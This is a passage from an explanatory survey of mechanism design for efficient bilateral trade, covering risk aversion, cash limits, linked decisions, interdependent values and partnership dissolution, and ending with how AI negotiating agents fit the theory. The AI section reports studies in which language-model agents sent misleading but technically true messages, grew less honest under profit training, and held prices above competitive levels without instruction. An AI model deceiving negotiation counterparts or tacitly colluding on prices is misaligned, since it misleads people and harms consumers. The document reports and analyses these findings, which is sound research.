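A seller with type *c* has utility 1 + *c* without the draw. The draw gives the seller an even chance of 2(1 + *c*), which has the same expected utility, so the seller is just willing to join. A buyer with type *v* has utility 1 without the draw and expected utility 1 + *v* with it. Neither party reports anything, so neither can lie, and no outsider adds money. If the two have different amounts of money, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total.

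The draw helps even when an ordinary sale is impossible. If both types are 0.5, the seller asks for at least 0.5 and the buyer will pay at most 0.33. Yet the draw raises the buyer's expected utility from 1 to 1.5 without lowering the seller's. This gain arises because money is worth 1.5 times as much to whoever has the good, and the draw always gives the money and the good to the same person. With quasilinear utility, the only possible gain comes from giving the good to whoever values it more, and that gain is too small to cover the information rents.

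However, the draw can give the good to a buyer with type 0.1 when the seller's type is 0.9. This outcome is Pareto efficient only because the seller then has no money to buy it back. The loser ends up with nothing, so both parties must be bound to the result before the draw.

Garratt and Pycia's general theorem assumes that the good is *normal*, meaning that people would pay more for it if they had more money. For every initial division of money except one, efficient trade is then possible if the parties' utility depends little enough on their private information or their types lie within narrow enough ranges. With quasilinear utility, narrow ranges don't help, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies even if, for example, cost and value both lie between 0.49 and 0.51.

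A fixed price can sometimes guarantee efficient trade. Suppose that utility is the logarithm of a person's money, plus θ if they have the good. The seller has 1 unit of money, the buyer has 9, and each person's θ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Every seller would accept a price of 1.02 and every buyer would pay 2.33, so a price of 2 always leads to a Pareto-efficient sale, even if the seller would enjoy the good more. The seller's minimum price is always below the buyer's maximum because the seller has less money and so values an extra unit of it more.

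In other cases, the mechanism must ask the parties for their types and run a lottery whose odds depend on their answers. Garratt and Pycia work through a case with the same form of utility, in which types are uniform between 2 and 100 and the seller starts with almost no money. A seller who reports a higher type is more likely to keep the good but receives less money. A seller with type 51 who reports honestly keeps the good with probability 50.5% and has an expected utility of 24.9. Reporting a type of 2 would bring the seller more money but lower the probability of keeping the good to 43.3% and the expected utility to 22.0.

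When efficiency requires a lottery, honesty is generally best for each party only on average over the other's possible types, so the parties again need a common prior. Garratt and Pycia prove that, for almost all utility functions of this kind, no efficient mechanism would keep the parties honest if they knew each other's types. The mechanism also depends on how much money each party has, which someone may have to verify.

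In a 2023 version of the paper, Garratt and Pycia report that efficient trade is possible even with substantial private information, given empirically grounded assumptions about risk aversion and the elasticity of trade. Risk aversion and wealth effects matter most when the good is valuable compared with the parties' wealth, such as a house or a family firm. A small purchase barely changes what money is worth to either side, so quasilinear utility is a good approximation and efficient trade remains impossible unless types vary very little.

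Risk aversion can also improve ordinary bargaining. Garratt and Pycia note that Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer bargaining approaches full efficiency as traders become extremely risk averse. These traders shade their offers less because they fear losing the trade.

### Limits on cash

Even if money is worth the same to everyone, some people may not have enough to make the required payments. The table shows the largest payment either party might have to make in the uniform example. Side bets require correlated types.

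| Mechanism | Largest payment |
|---|---|
| Fixed price of 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Sealed offers | 0.75 |
| Symmetric expected-externality mechanism | 0.75 |
| Groves payments, before any fee | Just under 1 |
| Side bets | No upper limit |

Side bets demand by far the most cash.

Two mechanisms can give people the same expected payoffs but require different amounts of cash. Pommey illustrates this in *Asymmetric Information, Liquidity Constraints, and Efficient Trade* with two bidders whose valuations are uniform on [0,1]. A bidder may need up to 1 in cash if the winner pays the loser's bid. If the winner pays their own bid, each bidder offers half their valuation and so needs at most 1/2.

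Pommey similarly adapts the expected-externality mechanism. In the uniform example, whoever ends up with the good pays the other party a third of their own reported valuation. A fixed transfer of 1/4 from the buyer to the seller again makes the two sides' average gains equal. Each type expects the same payoff as before, but the buyer's largest payment falls from 0.75 to 0.58 and the seller's from 0.25 to 0.08. Some types still expect to lose, so the parties must agree early.

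Limited cash also changes the budget test, whose left side adds up the most that each party would be willing to contribute. If a party has less cash than that, Pommey counts only the cash it has. When all valuations have the same range, an efficient, voluntary mechanism with exact budget balance exists if and only if this revised test holds.

Two equal partners with uniform valuations would each contribute up to 3/8, and the test requires a total of 2/3. They can therefore dissolve the partnership efficiently if each has at least 1/3 in cash. Cramton and colleagues' simple auction could require 0.42, and their bidding game could require 0.50.

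If one partner is short of cash, equal shares may no longer work. Suppose one partner has plenty and the other has only 0.255. With equal shares, the two can contribute 0.375 and 0.255, which is less than the 2/3 needed. If the poorer partner instead owns 70%, the richer partner will contribute up to 0.455 and the poorer partner still contributes 0.255, so the total of 0.71 is enough.

Adding buyers can increase the cash each buyer needs. Pommey considers a seller who has ample cash and values the good at almost nothing, facing buyers with uniform valuations. For trade to be efficient, each buyer needs cash of at least 0.33 if there are two buyers, 0.50 if there are three and 0.80 if there are nine. With more buyers, the highest valuation tends to be higher, which raises the payments needed to get everyone to report their valuations truthfully.

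### Trading without money

People who can't use money can show how much they want something by queueing or putting in effort, but that time and effort is wasted. Suppose two people with uniform valuations between 0 and 1 want a good that nobody owns. In an auction, the winner pays 1/3 on average, and someone else receives the money. If the good instead goes to whoever is prepared to queue longer, and both value their time equally, together they waste time worth 1/3 on average. The good is worth 2/3 on average to the person who gets it, so the net benefit is 1/3, compared with 1/2 from a coin toss. Delay in bargaining is wasteful in the same way when a seller holds out to prove that their cost is high.

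*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) avoids this waste by grouping many similar decisions and limiting how often each person can claim each type. In one example, two people choose between options A and B. Each person's preference for B over A is −2, −1, 1 or 2, with equal probability. If they disagree, the person with the stronger preference should get their way, but under that rule each would claim to have a strong preference.

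For a single decision, the best rule that treats the people and the options equally is a vote, with a coin toss to break ties. It makes the wrong choice one time in eight. Jackson and Sonnenschein link two such decisions and require each person to mark one as more important, which reduces mistakes to one in sixteen.

With many decisions, each person has to claim each of the four preferences a quarter of the time. Someone who exaggerates a weak preference must then understate a strong one elsewhere, so exaggerating doesn't help. As the number of decisions grows, the average payoff in every equilibrium approaches what it would be if everyone were honest and every choice were efficient. A person who reports as honestly as the quotas allow can secure nearly that payoff whatever the others do, and the most any coalition can gain per decision shrinks towards zero.

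Jackson and Sonnenschein apply the same method to bilateral trade. The buyer's value for each item is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and the seller's cost is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, all equally likely. Each party must report each valuation for a fifth of the items, so a buyer can no longer understate every value. They trade an item whenever its reported value exceeds its reported cost, at the price halfway between the two reports.

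This version still uses money, because the seller needs something in return for the goods. The quotas replace only the payments that reward honesty. Without money, the buyer and seller would have to exchange favours, with each sometimes giving something up for the other.

The quotas also force some false reports, because a buyer with 100 items will rarely have exactly 20 at each value. On average, about 8% of the buyer's reports must be false with 100 items and 0.8% with 10,000. This share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of decisions. Zachary Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* allows more detailed reports, which makes the losses shrink exponentially. In *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) found that the original definition of an approximately honest report was too strict, but the main theorem holds with a looser one.

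The parties must accept or reject the trades as a whole. A seller who has high costs for most of the items may expect to lose, so Jackson and Sonnenschein let either party reject the whole set after seeing the results. This becomes rare as the number of items grows. If the decisions are spread over time, the parties also have to be patient, because discounting limits how many decisions matter to them.

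The method requires valuations to be independent from one decision to the next and their frequencies to be known. If a buyer's highest value comes up 30% of the time and the lowest 10%, a quota of one fifth for each value forces at least 10% of the reports to be false, however many items there are. Values that rarely change cause a similar problem, because a buyer who values every item highly this year cannot honestly report low values for a fifth of them. The method also cannot help with a single sale, because it works by linking several decisions.

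## Values that depend on what others know

Almost every mechanism so far has relied on *private values*, meaning that each party knows what the good is worth to it and would not change that value on learning what the other party knows. Values for a used car are instead *interdependent*, because what the seller knows about the car's condition affects what it is worth to the buyer.

Suppose a car is good with probability 0.2 and bad otherwise. A good car is worth 40 to the seller and 50 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth 20 to the seller and 30 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which it is, but both know that a sale always creates a gain of 10. For every car to sell, good and bad cars must have the same price, because sellers would otherwise claim to have whichever kind earned more. The seller of a good car needs at least 40, but the buyer expects an average car to be worth only 34. Kunimoto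 and Zhang (2019), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, take this example from Myerson's 1991 textbook. It is a version of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, that George Akerlof described in 1970.

The best voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism sells good cars only part of the time. If good cars sell at 40 with probability *q*, the seller of a bad car could gain 20*q* by passing it off as good, and so must be paid 20 + 20*q* to report its quality truthfully. The buyer's expected gain is then 8 − 14*q*, so *q* can be at most 4/7 before the buyer expects a loss.

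Interdependence does not always prevent efficient trade. In an example from Nishimura's *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (2019), a car is worth 100 or 200 to the seller, depending on its quality, and the buyer values it at 100 more, or 200 more if they drive often. All four combinations of quality and driving habits are equally likely. A fixed price between 200 and 250 would always lead to a sale. But if the seller chooses the terms after learning the quality, standard tests of which equilibria are plausible predict that a good car sells only a third of the time. The seller accepts this lower chance of a sale to convince the buyer that the car is good.

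### Signals that a mechanism cannot separate

Groves payments give a party no reason to lie when its report can change its payment only by changing the decision. In the first car example, the seller's report also changes the estimate of the buyer's value, so a seller who calls a bad car good would receive 50 instead of 30 for the same sale.

In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (1999, published 2001), Jehiel and Moldovanu ask whether any other payments could work. They impose no participation or budget-balance constraints, so their impossibility results hold even with an unlimited subsidy. The results assume that the parties' signals (their private information) are independent.

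A mechanism can reward a report only through what the reporter receives, so it cannot reliably separate two signals that give the reporter the same preferences, even if the difference matters to someone else. *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2003) gives an example. Firm 1 knows how much oil a tract holds, *q*, and its own fixed cost of extraction, *c*. The tract is worth 2*q* − *c* to firm 1 and *q* to firm 2.

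| Oil, *q* | Firm 1's cost, *c* | Worth to firm 1 | Worth to firm 2 | Efficient owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Firm 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Firm 2 |

Any payment that persuades firm 1 to give up a tract worth 1.2 to it would also persuade it to give up one worth 1.1. Efficiency requires firm 1 to give up the tract worth 1.2 and keep the one worth 1.1, so no payments can make the outcome efficient.

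Jehiel and Moldovanu's main theorem covers cases where every signal matters to the party that holds it. Suppose party *i* has a separate signal about each option, and let *a*ₖⱼ be the amount by which one unit of its signal about option *k* raises party *j*'s payoff from that option. If *k* and *m* are two options that might each be chosen, an efficient and truthful mechanism can exist only if

*a*ₖᵢ / *a*ₘᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ₖⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ₘⱼ.

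This is the *congruence condition*. The left side is the relative weight of the two signals in party *i*'s own payoff, and the right side is their relative weight in the total payoff.

For example, suppose two firms must adopt the same technical standard, A or B, and only firm 1 has tested them. Under A, firm 1's profit equals A's score and firm 2 earns nothing. Under B, each firm's profit equals B's score. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, total profit is 3 under A and 2 under B. If A scores 5 and B scores 3, total profit is 5 under A and 6 under B. Firm 1 earns 2 more under A in both cases, so it has no reason to report them differently. Charging firm 1 exactly 2 for choosing A would make it indifferent, and so willing to report honestly in these two cases. But if A scored 2 and B scored 0.5, the same charge would lead firm 1 to choose B, although total profit is higher under A.

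The proof treats party *i*'s expected payoff as a surface above its signals. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that the mechanism chooses option *k*, averaged over the other parties' signals. If honesty is best, the surface rises at the rate *a*ₖᵢ*p*ₖ as the signal about *k* increases. Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to climbing a mountain, where the height gained does not depend on the path. The slopes in different directions must therefore fit together, which requires

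*a*ₖᵢ × ∂*p*ₖ/∂*s*ₘ = *a*ₘᵢ × ∂*p*ₘ/∂*s*ₖ,

where *s*ₖ and *s*ₘ are the two signals. An efficient choice satisfies the same equation with Σⱼ *a*ₖⱼ and Σⱼ *a*ₘⱼ in place of *a*ₖᵢ and *a*ₘᵢ. Both equations can hold only if the congruence condition does.

The condition holds when values are private, because the sums then contain only party *i*'s own weights. It also holds when each signal affects everyone equally. Otherwise, it holds only if the weights happen to match exactly, and almost any small change in them would break it. Jehiel and Moldovanu also show that when a bidder's information has a private part and a common part, exact efficiency fails even if the common part affects the other bidder only slightly. When the effect is slight, the mistakes are small, since they occur only when the bidders' valuations are close.

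### Auctions when each party has one signal

If each party has only one signal, the condition is an inequality instead of an exact equality. Ranking the options by how much a party's signal raises its own payoff must give the same order as ranking them by how much the signal raises the total payoff. For a single good, this means that a bidder's signal must raise the bidder's own valuation more than that of any rival the bidder might compete with for the good. This requirement is called *single crossing*.

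Suppose each of two bidders values a good at its own signal plus half the other's, and their signals are 0.8 and 0.4. The good is then worth 1.0 to the bidder with the higher signal and 0.8 to the other. If the winner paid the loser's valuation as calculated from both reports, it could lower the price by understating its own signal. The mechanism should instead charge the loser's valuation as if the winner's signal were 0.4, the lowest that could still win. The price is then 0.6, and the winner's report cannot change it.

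Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin designed an auction that is efficient under single crossing even if the seller doesn't know how the bidders' valuations depend on each other's signals. Motty Perry and Philip Reny extended the approach to sales of several identical units, for bidders who differ from each other and value each extra unit less.

These auctions are only ex post incentive compatible, so a bidder may gain by lying if the others lie. Suppose a bidder with a signal of 0.7 reports 0.4. A rival with a signal of 0.3 can then overstate it, win, and pay 0.6 for a good worth 0.65. *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* finds that this kind of generalised VCG mechanism has many equilibria, many of them inefficient. It also gives conditions under which only the efficient equilibrium remains once bidders repeatedly rule out dominated strategies. The payments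 can also lead bidders to gather too much or too little information before the auction, according to a result by Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki that Mezzetti cites.

### Paying on realised payoffs

The Jehiel–Moldovanu theorem assumes that all reports come before the decision. But a firm that wins an oil tract eventually learns how much oil it holds. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, uses this later information in a *two-stage mechanism*:

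1. The parties report their signals, and the mechanism carries out the decision that is efficient if the reports are true.
2. Each party observes its own payoff from the decision and reports it.
3. The mechanism pays each party the total payoff that the others report, less a charge whose average its own reports cannot change.

In the oil example, if firm 2 gets the tract, firm 1 receives the payoff *q* that firm 2 later reports. Firm 1 therefore compares 2*q* − *c* with *q*, as efficiency requires. It keeps the tract worth 1.1 because giving it up would bring only 1.0, and it gives up the tract worth 1.2 because doing so brings 1.5. Firm 2 pays the *q* that firm 1 reported at the start, so the budget balances if both are honest. The method still works if the realised payoff is random, as long as its average is *q*.

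The two-stage mechanism also solves the first car example. The seller receives 5 less than the value the buyer later reports, and the buyer pays 5 less than the value implied by the seller's description. An honest seller gets 45 for a good car and 25 for a bad one, and the buyer always gains 5. The seller of a bad car can't profit by calling it good, because the buyer will later report a value of 30. Kunimoto and Zhang show that a mechanism of this kind always makes trade efficient, voluntary and balanced when only the seller has private information.

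The weak point is the report of the realised payoff. It cannot affect the reporting party's own payment, because that party would then report whatever payoff brought in the most money. So the buyer receives the same payment whether or not the report about the car is true. For a bribe of 1, the buyer might report that a bad car is worth 50, which would bring the seller another 20 from the operator. Mezzetti also notes that the mechanism has other equilibria, and that the budget balances only if everyone is honest. The final payments must wait until the parties know their payoffs, which could take years for an oil tract.

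Mezzetti describes another version, called *shoot the liar*, which fines a party if its original report is inconsistent with someone else's realised payoff. With two bidders, the winner pays the full value implied by the two reports. A bidder who understates its signal pays less if it wins, but if it loses, the winner's realised value is inconsistent with its report and it is fined. With a large enough fine, both bidders report honestly and the seller receives the entire surplus, even though the bidders' signals are independent.

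If signals are correlated, side bets can reward honesty without waiting for payoffs, but the payments may be very large. Much smaller payments suffice when each party is *informationally small*, meaning that its signal adds little to what the others already know. If ten firms have tested the same ground, for example, one firm's report barely changes the estimate, so the firm has little to gain by lying. *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems* builds on a 2014 result by Richard McLean and Andrew Postlewaite that small changes to VCG payments restore the incentive to be honest in such cases. In the first of its two stages, the parties report what they know about the common facts. Once that information is public, the second stage can use an ordinary VCG mechanism for private values.

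### Trade and partnerships

Even when single crossing holds and a subsidy could make trade efficient, interdependence affects how large the subsidy must be. In 1991, Thomas Gresik studied the best voluntary trading mechanisms for interdependent values. *Partnerships, Lemons and Efficient Trade* (Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 1999; published 2003) then combined bilateral trade, lemons and partnerships in one model. It shows that efficient trade is harder to achieve than with private values if each party's valuation rises with the other's signal, and easier if it falls.

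Suppose two parties each value the good at their own signal plus η times the other's signal, and the signals are independent and uniform on [0,1]. The table follows from formulas in *Optimal structure and dissolution of partnerships* (Loertscher and Wasser, 2019). A negative surplus is a deficit.

| η | Surplus with equal shares | Largest share that allows efficiency | Surplus with a single owner |
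|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.167 | 91% | −0.083 |
| 0 | 0.083 | 79% | −0.167 |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | 70% | −0.208 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | −0.250 |
| 0.75 | −0.042 | None | −0.292 |

Equal partners with private values (η = 0) have a surplus. As η rises, their valuations move closer together, so the average gain from giving the good to the right partner, (1 − η)/6, shrinks. The information rents stay the same, because they depend only on how a partner's own signal affects its own valuation. For equal partners they total 1/12, which exceeds the gain once η is above 0.5, and then no division of the good works. Fieseler and colleagues find that dissolution can fail at any shares even when the common part of the valuations is arbitrarily small.

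Loertscher and Wasser show that equal shares are still the best choice in such cases if the partners' signals have the same distribution. At η = 0.75, the best unsubsidised mechanism leaves both partners with their half-shares when both signals lie between about 0.22 and 0.78, which happens 31% of the time. It captures about 83% of the possible gains.

Sharing ownership can make efficient trade harder when only one partner is informed. Jehiel and Pauzner (2004), in *Partnership Dissolution with Interdependent Values*, consider a start-up owned by an inventor and a venture-capital fund. Suppose the firm is worth *w* to the inventor and 0.3 + 0.5*w* to the fund, where *w* is uniform on [0,1] and only the inventor knows it. The fund should own the firm when *w* is below 0.6. An inventor with *w* = 0.6 gains least from taking part, whatever share they hold, so the fund must always trade at a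 price that values the whole firm at 0.6. It buys the inventor's share when the firm is worth only 0.45 to it on average, and sells its own share when the firm is worth 0.70 to it on average, so it loses on average either way. Efficient dissolution therefore needs a subsidy of 0.09 if the inventor owns everything, 0.065 with equal shares, and 0.04 if the fund owns everything. The partners would do best to transfer full ownership to the fund before the inventor learns *w*.

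Segal and Whinston show that a well-chosen status quo ensures participation, and their result extends to interdependent values that meet a form of congruence. Loertscher and Wasser note that the result's conditions exclude the cases in which Fieseler and colleagues prove impossibility.

Ending the partnership may also be the wrong outcome. *Efficient Resolution of Partnership Disputes* (Fershtman and Szabadi, 2020) models a business that is worth θ₁ to the first partner or θ₂ to the second if one of them runs it alone, and θ₁ + θ₂ − *k* if they stay together, where *k* measures the damage from their dispute. They should stay together when θ₁ and θ₂ both exceed *k*. If *k* is too small, no voluntary mechanism can always reach the right decision without a subsidy, because each partner already does well under the status quo and must be offered more to take part.

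Two-stage mechanisms are less effective in bilateral trade when both sides have private information. In an example with uniform signals, Kunimoto and Zhang find that some types always refuse to join the generalised two-stage Groves mechanism. The shoot-the-liar mechanism can still work if the seller's valuation depends on the buyer's signal at least as strongly as the buyer's depends on the seller's. Suppose the seller values the good at *s* + 0.5*b* and the buyer at *b* + 0.25*s*, where *s* and *b* are their signals. The buyer pays the full value implied by the reports. If there is no sale, the seller keeps the good, learns its worth and can tell whether the buyer lied. A fine of 0.3 is enough to keep the buyer honest, but the seller receives the entire gain from trade. If the buyer's valuation depends more strongly on the seller's signal than the seller's does on the buyer's, some buyers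 always trade, so the seller never keeps the good and cannot detect their lies.

Kunimoto and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient bilateral trade with interdependent values*, propose an approximate form of shoot the liar that makes voluntary trade nearly efficient for a range of interdependent valuations. They also identify the limits of this range and when exact efficiency is possible. In markets with many traders, no one has to wait for realised payoffs. *Double auction with interdependent values* describes an ex post incentive compatible mechanism whose outcome approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

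## How far AI agents meet the conditions

The theory treats each party as a single decision-maker that owns its money, knows its type and chooses its own report. With today's AI assistants, the user has the valuation and the money, a developer trains the model, and the model writes the offers. A payment can therefore make an assistant honest only if the user or the developer responds to it. AI agents with their own goals and property would count as parties in the theory, but they remain hypothetical, and almost all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns assistants.

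### Bargaining without a mechanism

The experiment closest to Myerson and Satterthwaite's setting is in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). Five language models bargained over 600 products, each as buyer and as seller against every model, in 15,000 negotiations. Each side had a private limit, the most the buyer could pay or the least the seller could accept. In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so there was nothing to gain from trade. In the rest, each model reached a deal between 86% and 98% of the time, depending on its role.

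These rates are high partly because the setting was easy. Second-hand goods made up 60% of the catalogue. For a second-hand item with a historical low price of 100, the seller's minimum price was between 60 and 90, and the buyer's maximum was between 40 and 210. A fixed price of 90 would have completed 89% of the worthwhile sales and captured 98% of the gains.

Some models agreed to deals even when trade offered no gains. GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of such negotiations with o3. When selling, o3, a reasoning model, opened by asking for about three times its limit. Where gains existed, it took 77% of them as a seller and 47% as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, took only 24% as a buyer and also closed the fewest deals.

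In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five newer models each bargain with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. They used Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed offers but added messages and allowed up to six rounds. Both sides, one side or neither side knew the other's limit. With 80 trials per model in each condition, 97.5% to 100% of trials ended in a deal.

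This did not test the theorem, because the seller's and buyer's ranges of possible limits never overlapped. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so a fixed price of $2.10 would always have been within both limits.

The surprise was in how the models divided the gains. Standard theory predicts that the better-informed side does better, but the uninformed side took more than half:

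| Model | Share taken by an uninformed buyer | Share taken by an uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

Uninformed agents opened with offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, while informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more. Another language model rated the informed agents' messages at about 1 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 1 means misleading but technically true. But these messages did not win the informed agents a better price.

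Training for profit made the agents tougher and less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, in one role, the price moved in that role's favour by 35% to 47% of the available gains, and the model's honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one case the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. Training both sides together led to fewer deals and cut total gains by up to 14 percentage points. Competing to train better bargainers could leave both sides worse off, which is a reason to want a mechanism.

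### Money and who owns it

Many mechanisms require parties to accept occasional losses, which an agent that trades often can bear more easily. Under the symmetric expected-externality mechanism, a buyer in the uniform example gains 0.083 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.224. Over 100 independent purchases, the buyer's total gain averages 8.3, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so an overall loss is very unlikely.

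But an assistant spends its user's money. If 100 users make one purchase each, the losses fall on different people. The developer could cover all the losses, but a user who does not fund the payments has a reason to overstate *v*.

Users would also have to authorise payments that buy nothing. Bergemann and colleagues instructed their agents never to make a deal that would lose money, which is a sensible rule for haggling. An agent that applied the same rule to every payment could not use the expected-externality mechanism, because buyers in that mechanism often pay without getting the good.

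Instructions about risk can distort reports too. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested four older models, with values from $0 to $49, in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's value is best in this auction, whatever one's attitude to risk. But telling the models to be risk-averse lowered their average bid from $2.67 below value to $4.71 below.

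### A shared prior

Two agents can consult the same price history or run the same public forecasting program, and each can know that the other has done so. People's beliefs rarely match this precisely. Software can also make good use of a known distribution, as Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*.

The researchers had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everyone valued green chips at $0.50, and each player's private value for every other colour was equally likely to be anything from $0.10 to $1.00. The researchers then replayed the same games with two language models from 2024 and with Bayesian agents, programs that start from the known distribution of values and update their beliefs after each accepted or rejected offer. The table shows average gains as a share of the most the group could have gained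 with full information and without any player losing.

| Players | Share of the maximum gains |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused. GPT-4o did about as well as people with a different strategy, making generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o accepted. It often gave up chips it could have traded on better terms later. Each group contained only one kind of player, so the study does not show how well GPT-4o's generous offers would work against a Bayesian agent.

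Language models can use the prior badly even when they have it. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, the prompt gave the range of the other side's possible limits, and uninformed agents made first offers near the end that favoured them. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, asking models to think about their opponents raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93.

Outside the laboratory, differences in data can also keep agents from sharing a prior. A retailer's agent may have millions of private sales records that a shopper's agent lacks. The two could agree to use a public forecast instead, but a retailer that knew the forecast was wrong would do better to act on its own records.

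### Commitment before information arrives

An operator can have an agent accept a mechanism before giving it the user's private data. This resembles the early commitment that makes efficient trade possible, except that the user may already know their value *v*. A buyer who knows that *v* is below about 0.41 expects to lose under the symmetric expected-externality mechanism, and so would choose an assistant that has not accepted it.

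A developer could instead enrol every copy of its assistant before users have any particular purchase in mind. This would work if users chose an assistant for all their purchases at once. Suppose a user expects to make two purchases, with independent values and no discounting. Even a user who values the first item at 0 is just willing to stay, because they expect to lose 1/12 on the first purchase and gain 1/12 on the second. But if that user can switch the assistant off for one purchase, they will skip the first and join for the second. The deficit then returns, as it does in Garrett's model when parties can hide the date on which they become ready to trade.

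Choosing an agent is a strategic decision. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, where two firms choose agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that looks up market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the second firm adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have earned 3.91 and 4.23.

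A platform that banned the tool would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47, though the second firm's profit would fall slightly, to 3.85. A developer or platform that commits on behalf of its users may therefore need to compensate some of them.

### Enforcement

Programs can carry out an agreement without waiting for a court. An escrow program that holds both sides' money can pay a fine or return a deposit as soon as the agreed event occurs. Conditional disclosure devices would go further by making one agent's behaviour depend on the other's code.

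AI agents already communicate through Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets them find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations have adopted it. Live uses include PayPal's agent services for merchants. The protocol specifies how messages travel, but it does not check whether a negotiation is efficient or rewards lying.

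Albayaydh and Zhao propose software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. In tests with two models and 30 trials per condition, structured rules raised the rate of agreement from about 97% and 93% to 100%, and the checks made outcomes less variable. Such software can reject an offer made out of turn, but it cannot check the valuation behind the offer, and it holds no money that could be used to penalize anyone.

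Someone therefore has to control the funds. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a platform that already charges for its services can adjust those charges to reward or penalise the choice of an agent, while open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that could do this. Even on a platform, a deposit does not bind a user who can reverse the payment after seeing the result.

### Correlation between copies of one model

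If two buyers use copies of one model to estimate what a good is worth, their valuations may be almost identical. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) points out that exact clones make the same bid in a second-price auction, so the winner is left with no gain. The seller therefore doesn't need a side bet to capture that gain. If the two buyers' values were instead independent and uniform on [0,1], they would keep an average of 1/3 between them.

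An assistant's estimate, however, is only part of what a good is worth to its user. In the earlier example, two buyers each value a unit at 2 or 3. If each valuation follows the model's shared estimate half the time and the user's own independent taste otherwise, the two valuations match 62.5% of the time. To extract the full rent, the seller must charge a buyer who reports 2 an extra 2.5 when the other buyer reports 3, and refund 1.5 when the other reports 2. If no buyer may lose more than 1, the seller recovers only 40% of the rent.

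The bet also fails if users know where their valuations come from. A buyer whose value of 2 reflects personal taste thinks the other buyer is equally likely to report 2 or 3, and so expects to lose 0.5 on the bet and refuses to join.

Developers can run two copies of a model on hundreds of thousands of sample goods, which is enough data to detect even a weak correlation between the copies' estimates. But they would learn little about users' tastes this way, and the correlation may change with the next version of the model. People's instructions also make copies behave differently. Qian and colleagues cite a marketplace experiment by Imas and co-authors in which people wrote prompts for agents that negotiated for them. The outcomes varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly.

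### Collusion between agents

Collusion is a threat mainly when a sponsor adds money, when several buyers or sellers compete, or when the operator favours one side.

Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets in which agents repeatedly set prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training and competitors could exploit them, which limited the danger of collusion. Language models don't need such training, and in experiments they have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

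Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, show how much an agent's pricing depends on the way a firm sets it up. In their simplest market, two sellers offer identical goods and every customer buys from the cheaper one, which should push prices down to about cost. Of the 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms tested, 25 ended close to this competitive price after ten million rounds.

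Language models that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Models that saw only a summary, and chose how often to charge each price once every 25 or 50 rounds, moved their prices towards the competitive level when they faced copies of themselves. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They warn regulators that inspecting a firm's prompts and model is not enough.

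This suggests that a mechanism's operator could discourage collusion by not publishing individual reports, but participants would then find it harder to check whether the operator had followed the rules.

Real markets may also be less collusive than these experiments. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms' agents differ in patience and information. But side bets work best when agents are alike, which may also make collusion easier. In the example where valuations match 62.5% of the time, if two copies of the same agent always reported 2, the seller's average revenue would fall from 5 to 1.

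Collusion can also involve the platform. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of shopping agents. Consumers lose even though the platform and the sellers never agree to this.

### Playing an unfamiliar mechanism

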